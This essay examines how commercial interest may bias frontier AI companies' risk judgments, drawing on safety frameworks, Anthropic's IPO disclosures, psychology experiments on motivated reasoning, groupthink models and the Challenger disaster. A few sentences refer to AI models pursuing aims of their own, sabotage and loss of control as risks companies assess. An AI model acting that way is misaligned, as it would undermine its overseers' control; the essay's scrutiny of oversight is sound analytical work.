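# Detecting motivated reasoning when safety and commercial interest agree

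## AI companies' risk judgments and the interests behind them

Motivated reasoning occurs when wanting a conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or accepts evidence, usually without the person noticing. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems are an obvious place to look for it, because they assess the dangers of products they also sell. When caution would cost such a company money, outsiders can watch whether it is cautious anyway. But when the option it considers safest is also profitable, outsiders can't tell whether its conclusion rests on the evidence or on its commercial interest.

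### How a company reaches a risk judgment

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of safety practices, covers nine such companies, including Meta in the United States, Mistral in Europe and DeepSeek in China. Each company must decide whether to train a given model, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to sell it and with what safeguards. These decisions rest on risk judgments, which are the company's stated conclusions about how dangerous a model or a course of action is.

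OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, sets out how the company assesses risk. OpenAI first names the kinds of severe harm it will look for, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. It currently has four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. Within each category, it describes tiers of ability. A model reaches the second tier for weapons, for instance, if it can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. Staff decide which test scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier, and then run the tests.

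OpenAI weighs the scores alongside other evidence, including trials in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, to reach what it calls "a holistic judgment". It then decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable and writes down why.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation called for stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic (2026) had determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its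 own. Anthropic added that it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Subjective assessments leave room for motivated reasoning, but they are not evidence that it occurred.

### Where the judgments appear and who makes them

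Companies publish their risk judgments in several kinds of document. A safety framework sets out how a company tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. Most frameworks include capability thresholds, which are preset levels of ability at which the company should strengthen safeguards or halt. A system card accompanies a model's release and reports its test results. Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all the models Anthropic has on the market and some that only its staff use, and must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. OpenAI is working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as an aspiration.

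Nearly all of this is a company's account of itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the transparency that the risk reports add but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, after approving the report. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are already creating much of the same risk, the board and the trust must approve the report too. This exception is sensible because a company in a race will always find that argument attractive.

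OpenAI's leadership can overrule the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also found it unclear whether any body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and spread the work across other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

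### What the companies stand to gain or lose

Anthropic's stock market listing makes its interests unusually easy to see, because public companies have to disclose their finances and governance. The listing, on November 19, 2026, raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Revenue is the most obvious interest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the registration document, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day, and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Leaving a finished model unsold is expensive for a company with commitments that large.

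Anthropic's employees also have a personal stake in its share price. They had about 1.8 billion stock options at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity pay, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*. The offer price was $83. By the end of the first day of trading, the holdings of the roughly 5,300 employees were worth more than $270 billion, and Cameron cites an estimate that nearly all of them became millionaires. The people who draft the risk reports, and the 200 or more who may read them unredacted, are therefore very likely to own stock whose price depends in part on what the company concludes. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That weakens the motive of private gain, but people who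 plan to do good with their money also have a reason to want more of it.

AI companies also fear falling behind their rivals. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to competitors if this fails. Automated AI research is also one of the dangers with a threshold in the company's safety framework, so Anthropic has to judge the risk of an ability it thinks its business depends on.

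Regulation can cost a company money through testing, paperwork and delay, but it may also protect the company's position by burdening competitors more. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reports suspicions that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies would preserve their lead, and that new controls could result in limits on the cheap Chinese models many American businesses use.

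Reputation also creates conflicting incentives. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calls safety central to Anthropic's brand but also tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow down its products. A serious accident would hurt any of these companies, which gives them a commercial reason to judge risks accurately. That reason is strongest for harms that would also affect the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else.

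Anthropic's legal structure is meant to keep these interests in check. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. However, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. They and the employees own a great deal of stock, and Mowshowitz concludes that together they could overrule the trust.

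### When safety and profit agree

In a lined-up case, the course a company judges safest also serves its commercial interest. The judgment can be permissive or restrictive. A permissive judgment allows profitable action, as when a company concludes that its new model is safe to release and the release brings in money for the next one. A restrictive judgment calls for limits. For example, a company may conclude that a model is too dangerous for general release, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in 2026, and announcing this also advertises the model's power.

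Discussions of safety in business more often concern conflicts, where the careful course costs money and the company must decide whether to pay. AI companies face such conflicts too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over the possible use of its model in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Choices like these are evidence of a company's motives, because a company that cared only about money would have been less likely to make them. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that the real test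 of Anthropic's public mission would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", which does not happen when safety and commercial interest agree.

An old rule of thumb is to believe interested witnesses most when they speak against their own interest. A car dealer who warns a customer about the gearbox is probably telling the truth, since he has no reason to invent the fault. The rule doesn't help the customer judge a dealer who praises the gearbox, because he may be lying, may have convinced himself, or may be selling a good car. Nor does it justify disbelieving every statement that serves the speaker's interest. Some AI models are safe to release, and a company that honestly reported this would use much the same words as one that had fooled itself.

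Restrictive judgments are also hard to assess. They sound like statements against interest, like the dealer's warning about the gearbox, but a company can benefit from calling its own product dangerous. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and a slower pace in September 2026, experts and analysts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), another Associated Press story, said the companies could gain public favor and a hand in writing the rules at a time when both wanted fresh capital. Anthropic answered that it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training. Anyone who wants to apply the rule must first work out which judgment serves the company's interest, and people can disagree about that in good faith when a company faces customers, investors and lawmakers all at once.

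Asking whether the speaker is sincere doesn't settle much either. The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, thought that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was surely sincere in proposing new rules, and also that the rules would be good for his business in the long term. Baker could be right about both, because people engaged in motivated reasoning also believe their conclusions. It is more useful to find out whether the company would have judged differently if the evidence had been different.

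### The critics' interests

Outsiders who want a disinterested opinion on these risk judgments have few people to ask. Rival businesses profit from cheap, freely available models and so have reason to call a warning exaggerated. Campaigners need the public and their donors to take the danger seriously, and the Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies, is a campaigning organization. In a report for Axios, Olson describes safety research groups that employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use the two companies' models for free and take money from funders concerned with human extinction. Skeptics also question the independence of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. People who complain that today's evaluators lack independence may also have a commercial interest, since some well-connected people in Washington told Axios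 that they were thinking of starting their own evaluation organizations.

The companies know about the problem. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers with a financial interest in the company and warns against teams whose income and standing depend entirely on AI developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules, including conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, for four outside groups that now work inside the company. Such rules can remove the most obvious conflicts, but not experts' existing opinions about frontier AI or their friendships in the industry.

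If everyone has an interest, discounting each speaker for bias leaves nobody to listen to, so it makes more sense to look for procedures that work even when the people in them are biased. There are four institutional checks of this kind. A company can commit to capability thresholds, which define what would count as dangerous, before it knows how its model will perform. It can let external evaluators test its models or review its risk judgments. It can enter an adversarial collaboration, a joint study with its critics in which both sides agree beforehand on the test and on what each possible result would mean. And it can give staff a dissent channel, a formal way to object to a decision and get an answer without being punished.

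## What motivated reasoning is and how it is shown

Whether any of these checks can work depends on how a wish influences a judgment. In the 1970s, many psychologists doubted that anyone had shown this happening. They accepted that people draw flattering conclusions, but said this might be only because those conclusions fit what people already believe. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the experiments and proposed a mechanism that many researchers have since adopted.

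### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Kunda defines motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. People can have an accuracy goal, which is to reach the right answer whatever it is, or a directional goal, which is to reach a particular answer. A safety tester who would be equally embarrassed to miss a danger or to report one that isn't there has an accuracy goal. A tester who hopes the model passes because its launch is scheduled for Thursday has a directional goal. Most people at work have some of each. Kunda calls reasoning under either goal motivated, but the worry about AI companies concerns directional goals.

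Experimenters give people accuracy goals by making mistakes matter more without making any answer more attractive, for instance by telling them that they will have to justify their judgments. People then tend to think harder and rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Accuracy goals don't always improve reasoning, however. Rewards for accuracy do little for people who lack a better method, and in one experiment Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details and reasoned worse.

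Kunda argues that people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and give up the conclusion if they can't. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they don't notice that wanting a different answer would have led them to different facts and rules. Wishes therefore influence beliefs most when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, people are more likely to rate themselves above average on vague traits than on precise ones, and this tendency shrinks when experimenters give the trait a specific definition.

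In motivated reasoning, people believe their conclusion but would have read the same evidence differently if they had hoped for the opposite. This is easy to confuse with other ways of being wrong. Suppose a company runs an ambiguous test of whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and concludes that it could not. If the executives privately think it could, they are lying. If the staff misread a spreadsheet, they have made an honest error, and could as easily have made one that delayed the launch. If the staff started out confident because they had seen several earlier models fail at the task, they may have weighed the new result correctly and differ from their critics only in their starting point.

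The distinction between lying and motivated reasoning matters to investigators because leaked messages can expose a liar, whereas a motivated reasoner's private messages will agree with the public statement. Motivated reasoning can also leave an honest error uncorrected. If a spreadsheet mistake delays a launch, someone will probably go back and check the figures, but a mistake that permits the launch may go unnoticed.

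### How a wish changes the search for evidence

The bias can begin with what comes to mind. Kunda and two colleagues led some people to believe that introversion was desirable and others to believe that extraversion was, then asked both groups to recall their own past behavior. Those led to value introversion recalled more introverted behavior, and recalled it faster, than those led to value extraversion. The effect was limited, however, and extraverts still described themselves as more extraverted than introverts did.

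Wishes may also affect which rules of inference people use. In one puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. People usually ignore the statistics on how likely a cab is to be green, but they used them when experimenters asked them to answer as the lawyer for the green cab company. Kunda cautions that playing a lawyer may simply have made people think harder. Either way, someone can make a valid argument because they have an interest in its conclusion.

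People also hold unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard. Kunda and a colleague gave people a detailed account of a study that found, depending on the version, that caffeine sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Heavy caffeine users who read that it sped up the disease, and light users who read that it slowed it down, listed fewer strengths in the study and rated its methods as less sound than other readers did. They still recognized which parts of the method were stronger, but marked them down. People can therefore read evidence carefully and still be biased, so a long and technically detailed risk report may also be biased.

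Finally, people stop looking once they have an answer that suits them. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), as described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. They told people that a saliva test would detect a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some were told that the test strip would change color if they had the deficiency, and others that it would change if they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. People who were hoping for a change waited longer before accepting the result. In a companion experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unflattering information. If they liked the student, they kept turning cards in search of something good. If they disliked the student, Decision Science News reports, they "turned over a few cards,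 shrugged and called it a day".

A safety team could bias its results without any single dishonest step. For example, a test might wrongly pass a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the team accepts any pass but finds a plausible technical reason to rerun a failure up to twice, and the runs are independent, the model's chance of passing rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). Each rerun might look reasonable to a reviewer, but the results are biased because the team never reruns a pass.

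### Judging a company from its side of the table

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports the experiments closest to a company's assessment of its own product. The researchers began with 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five short cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sporting goods retailer wanted to count all the fees from its new membership program, including lifetime memberships, as income for the current year. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering an investment in it.

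Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor (p = .037). They also put somewhat more favorable figures on the disputed items, but Moore and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant. (The statistics they print for it, F = 4.07 and p = .081, don't fit each other, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

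The difference of eight percentage points is modest, but it came from a few words on a page. The auditors had no real client and no fee at stake. They also had reason to be on guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. The experiment doesn't show whether they believed their own verdicts or were giving an imagined client what it would want.

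Moore and colleagues recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. Everyone read the same packet about a company called E-Settle. The agents advised their own side on the company's value, and the buyer and seller negotiated a price. Each agent also gave the experimenters a private valuation that neither side would see. The experimenters asked for complete impartiality and paid an agent an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

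Sellers' agents privately valued E-Settle at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, though both had read the same packet and both stood to gain from accuracy. If the agents had only been exaggerating for their clients, their private valuations should have been similar.

Moore and colleagues found that the way agents were paid had no significant effect on their private valuations. Some agents received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some the chance of up to $10 in future business from the client. Even those on a flat fee favored their own side. But only 56 people served as agents, spread over six combinations of role and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

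A third experiment, with another 112 people, put every agent on the flat fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with them first. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations ($16.5 million) than buyers' agents ($11.3 million). Agents who never met their clients seemed to favor their clients' side less, but the difference may have been chance. This time buyers and sellers also gave private valuations. Although they too were paid for accuracy, buyers averaged $11.0 million and sellers $18.4 million.

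These results suggest that an AI company couldn't make its risk assessors neutral just by paying them a flat salary with no stock, because they would still work for the company whose model they were assessing. The laboratory figures are limited evidence, however, because three dollars is a small reward and nobody in the experiments risked prosecution for fraud, as a real auditor might. The agents may also have wanted to stay consistent with the advice they had given in public. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that working professionals also have public positions to stay consistent with.

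### The objection from prior beliefs

Much of the other evidence for motivated reasoning compares people who already disagreed. In an experiment that Kunda discusses, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read one study that found it deterred crime and another that found it did not. Each side was more critical of the study that contradicted its view. They may have been protecting a belief they cherished, or the study may have seemed less plausible given what they already believed.

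American Republicans are less likely than Democrats to accept that human activity is a main cause of climate change. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that the evidence for motivated reasoning here fits equally well with people who are trying to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue more broadly that the standard experimental designs often undermine researchers' causal conclusions. Randomly assigning people pleasant or unpleasant news doesn't solve the problem, because the pleasant news is usually also the news they expected.

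Two people can draw opposite conclusions about a test from the same result without motivated reasoning, if they started with different beliefs about the model being tested. Suppose two analysts each think a new safety test is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound test gives the right verdict 90% of the time, and a worthless one is a coin toss. The result is "dangerous". An analyst who was 90% sure beforehand that the model was safe would expect that result 18% of the time from a sound test (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) and 50% of the time from a worthless one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, this analyst should now put the chance that the test is sound at 18/(18 + 50), or about 26%. An analyst who was 90% sure that the model was dangerous would expect the result 82% of the time from a sound test, and so should put the chance at 82/(82 + 50), or about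 62%.

An AI company that dismisses an alarming result may be in the first analyst's position, and critics who dismiss a reassuring one may be in the second's. But the company's initial confidence may have come from earlier wishful thinking, and if so, updating correctly from it doesn't make the conclusion a good one.

Researchers have tried to rule out prior beliefs as the explanation in several ways. Kunda gave men and women an article that claimed caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Consumption made no difference among the men, who had presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine. The gap among the women also disappeared when the article described the risk as minor. Moore and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning people to a side in a dispute over a company they had no history with. Participants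 might still have treated their client's valuation as evidence of the company's worth, but the gap between the two sides remained when the researchers adjusted for it.

### A test with nothing to learn

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a neater solution, which was to give people messages from which a perfectly rational person would learn nothing. The experiment went through three steps for each question:

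1. Participants guessed a number, such as the American murder rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They earned most by giving their median, the figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low.
2. A message told them that the true answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. It came at random from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants did not know which.
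3. They stated the probability that the message had come from True News, and earned more for accuracy.

Someone whose median guess is 50 murders per million thinks the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower. True News would send the message "greater" only if the answer were higher, and Fake News would send it only if the answer were lower. By her own beliefs, each source is equally likely to send this message, so it shouldn't change her opinion about which one sent it. That holds whatever her politics or her guess, because the message is always relative to the guess.

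Thaler writes the model in log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up:

log-odds of True News after the message = log-odds before it + log [P(message | True) / P(message | Fake)] + φ × (motive)

The middle term is the ordinary weight of the evidence. Here both probabilities are one half, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero. The last term is how much more attractive it is to believe the message is true than false, multiplied by φ, the person's susceptibility to such wishes. A rational person has a φ of zero and gives the same answer after either message. If people trust the message more when it suits their party, the last term must be affecting their answers. People who are merely stubborn or slow to update will not produce that pattern, since they too should treat the two messages alike.

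Thaler ran the experiment in 2018 with about 1,000 Americans recruited online, on nine political topics that included crime, climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination. Participants rated messages that favored their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it. The gap was larger among strong partisans, and it was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics. Ratings of messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell in between. A replication a year later confirmed the main results.

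The design leaves room for other explanations, and Thaler checked the obvious ones. Some participants might not have understood what a median is, but the effect was about the same among those whose stated range was symmetrical around their guess. Others might have given answers that favored their party without believing them. If so, their first guess should already have favored the party, and they would have had no reason to shift it further. Yet participants who could guess again moved more often in their party's direction. It is harder to rule out that people guessed hastily at first and reached their real, more partisan opinion when the message made them think again, though Thaler found no sign that they spent longer on messages they would welcome.

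The experiment shows that motivated reasoning exists and can't always be explained as rational updating, but it doesn't show that the effect is large everywhere. Thaler notes that earlier experiments that gave people partly informative good and bad news had mixed results. In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) looked for motivated reasoning about climate change among 4,000 American adults and found no evidence that it explained denial.

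An outsider also can't apply Thaler's method to a published risk judgment, because the results of a real safety test are supposed to be informative and outsiders rarely know what the company expected before it saw them. A company could run a version on its own staff by asking for their median forecasts of a model's test scores and then sending them messages of Thaler's kind. That would measure a tendency across many answers, but a 9-point average gap wouldn't show which particular judgments motivated reasoning had changed.

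### When accountability helps

A natural remedy is to make people explain their judgments to others. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that this reduces bias only under specific conditions. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it. They must not know the audience's views, and the audience must be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how they reasoned than in which answer they gave. People in that position can't tell the audience what it wants to hear, so they look for objections it might raise and deal with them in advance.

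Timing matters because people have to take the extra care while reading the evidence. Kunda cites experiments by Tetlock in which telling people they would have to justify their judgments reduced bias if they were told before they saw the information, but had no effect if they were told between seeing it and giving their judgments.

Under other conditions, accountability mostly changes what people say. If they know what the audience thinks, they shift towards its opinion. If they have already committed themselves, they focus on defending the commitment. Fox and Staw found in 1979 that decision makers were most inclined to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

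This is discouraging for a company whose assessors write for executives whose hopes they know, after management has announced a launch date. Asking the assessors for a longer justification may only produce a better excuse. Accountability for results is more promising where results arrive often. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) found that forecasters who answered for both their reasoning and their results were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning alone. Forecasters soon find out whether they were right, but a company that wrongly judges a catastrophic risk to be small may not learn of its mistake for years, or may learn of it too late.

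### Why sincerity proves little

Asking people whether their interests influenced them is the simplest test, but they may greatly underestimate the influence. When Moore and colleagues asked agents to rate the bias in their private valuations from 0 to 10, the average was 4.6, so the agents were aware of some bias. But buyers' agents estimated that their role had lowered their valuations by only about $130,000, while their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. The agents' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% of agents were that close.

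Thaler's participants had a similar blind spot. Some of them could pay to see a message. They were willing to pay something, which suggests that they expected to learn from it, but they offered no more for messages on political topics than on neutral ones. Thaler takes this as a sign that they didn't expect their own reasoning to be distorted.

People who examine their own reasoning can see the considerations that came to mind, which may all be true and relevant, but not those that a different wish would have brought up. In 2004 Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia refused to withdraw from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, a friend who had recently taken him on a duck-hunting trip, and said that the friendship would not affect his judgment. Moore and colleagues point out that Scalia could have been sincere and still wrong about that.

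## How an organization comes to believe what pays

Many people contribute to a company's risk judgment, so it can drift towards the profitable answer even if none of them is badly biased. Concessions too small to worry anyone can add up over several years, and colleagues can help one another ignore bad news. The company's view can also change without anyone changing their mind, if the people who would have objected leave.

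### Small accommodations

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* argues that bias usually enters while an auditor is forming an opinion. Professional codes for auditors tend to assume instead that the auditor first forms an honest opinion and then decides whether to report it. Threats of punishment do little to prevent the bias the paper describes, because the auditor isn't aware of doing anything wrong.

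Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for a process in which pressures to slant a conclusion build up so gradually that most professionals don't notice them. They imagine an auditor whose client uses an accounting practice that is barely within the rules. In the first year the auditor allows it. In the second the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and the auditor says nothing, because objecting would mean having to explain last year's decision. In the third the auditor approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping the client will fix the problem before the next audit, and by the fourth the auditor and client are covering it up together.

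Objecting gets harder every year, because it would expose the earlier approvals. It also brings an immediate and certain loss, such as an angry client, while going along brings only a chance of disgrace at some unknown date. People often take that risk. Going along is easier still when the work is someone else's. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more willing to endorse another person's biased proposal than to make one themselves. A manager who signs off someone else's draft risk report is in much the same position.

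The four-year story is a hypothesis. It fits several studies that found audits got worse the longer an auditor worked with a client, but researchers disagree about whether lucrative consulting work made auditors more lenient. Some people do notice what is happening. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had an internal standards group to keep its auditors honest, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron, the energy company that later collapsed in an accounting scandal.

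### Denial that spreads

Moral seduction could happen to an auditor working alone. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, works out when people will ignore bad news together. In this economic model, everyone in a group sees the same news about a joint project and then decides whether to keep working on it. Each person's payoff, before subtracting the cost of their own effort, is

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × colleagues' average effort]

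Here θ is the project's value per unit of effort, which is θH after good news and θL after bad news. The weight 1 − α measures how much each person's fate depends on colleagues. People also enjoy looking forward to success and suffer from dread. After bad news, they can accept it and stop working, or they can explain it away, stay hopeful and keep working on a project that is no longer worth the effort.

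Whether one person's denial encourages another's depends on whether θL is positive or negative. Suppose a bank's staff are writing ordinary mortgages as a mild recession begins. The loans still make some money (θL > 0), so a clerk benefits if overoptimistic colleagues keep lending, which gives the clerk less reason to deny the bad news. Now suppose the bank is buying mortgage securities that may be worthless (θL < 0). Every colleague who keeps buying adds to the loss the clerk would have to admit, so denial becomes more attractive as more colleagues are in denial, a pattern Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion".

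Nobody in the model is copying a better-informed colleague, since they all saw the same news, and nobody has to fear punishment for speaking up. The same group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

and if its members' attachment to hope falls in a middle range. The letter q stands for the probability, beforehand, that the news will be good. If q is 0.9, θH is 4 and θL is −4, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 4(1 − α). The condition then holds whenever colleagues' effort has more than a fifth of the weight in each person's payoff.

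Denial also tends to spread from managers to workers. Workers can lose their jobs if a manager invests too optimistically, while the manager loses little if workers try harder than the facts justify. Workers' realism therefore depends much more on the manager's than the manager's does on theirs.

Bénabou expects collective denial mainly in ventures that use new and complex technology, usually make money but carry a small chance of disaster, and are hard for their members to leave. Much of that fits a frontier AI company. But in his model, denial spreads when one member's denial harms colleagues and so makes the truth more painful for them to face. If an unsafe release would mostly hurt people outside the company while raising the value of every employee's stock, denial would not spread in this way.

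The evidence from real companies is suggestive. Enron's employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved it, though they could have at almost any time. At the investment bank Bear Stearns, employees held 30% of the bank's stock until the last day. Employees who knew their company was in trouble would presumably have sold, although loyalty or inertia could have stopped them. A more informative comparison comes from the housing bubble, when mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than real estate lawyers, or than financial analysts who covered other industries. This suggests that the managers believed in the housing market their business depended on.

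### Selection without a change of mind

A selection effect can bias a group whose members are all honest. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Cardiologists disagreed about these drugs in the late 1970s. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard thought they could be dangerous and judged them by whether patients survived, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks.

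Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick measure. Those researchers published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became the standard. When Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect, the companies canceled his contracts. In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

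Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him, so he could truthfully have said that their money didn't change his mind. A skeptic might still suspect an unconscious influence. To rule that out, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of researchers whom funding could not influence:

- Twenty researchers choose between two treatments, which really succeed 50% and 45% of the time. Each has a slightly different method, which can make a treatment look better or worse than it is.
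- They revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of colleagues.
- When a researcher leaves, the newcomer takes over the method of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one.
- Industry sells the worse treatment, and pays for extra trials by anyone whose method flatters it enough.

Industry funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding made it less likely still. Funding didn't have this effect if all the researchers started with the same method, because industry then had no differences in method to select from. An independent funder that rewarded the most productive researchers also did harm, since many of them were productive because of industry funding. The funder did better when it ignored industry-funded trials in choosing whom to support.

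A simulation can't show how often this happens, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen in a company. Suppose 30 of 100 staff think a release is unsafe, and 20 of them leave. A survey then finds 10 of the remaining 80 opposed, so opposition has fallen from 30% to 12.5% although nobody changed their mind. If the company fills the 20 vacancies with people who favor the release, opposition falls to 10%. Even if 30% of the new staff object, it rises only to 16%. Staff have resigned from AI companies over safety, so the example is plausible. Promotion can have the same effect on the group that makes the decisions.

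### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the seals in a joint of one booster rocket had failed and let hot gas leak through. The seals included rubber rings called O-rings.

In December 1982, NASA rated these rings "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and that their failure could destroy the shuttle. Inspectors later found a joint in which the main ring had failed and the second was damaged. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall center, placed a constraint on further launches in July 1985. He then waived it six times in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials in charge of launches knew about neither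 the constraint nor the waivers. The project also did not log erosion of the rings as an anomaly, so NASA's system for tracking problems from one flight to the next missed it.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which describes how officials reassured themselves. Gas had eroded one ring to a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. That bridge has no safety factor, because its designers didn't mean the beam to crack at all.

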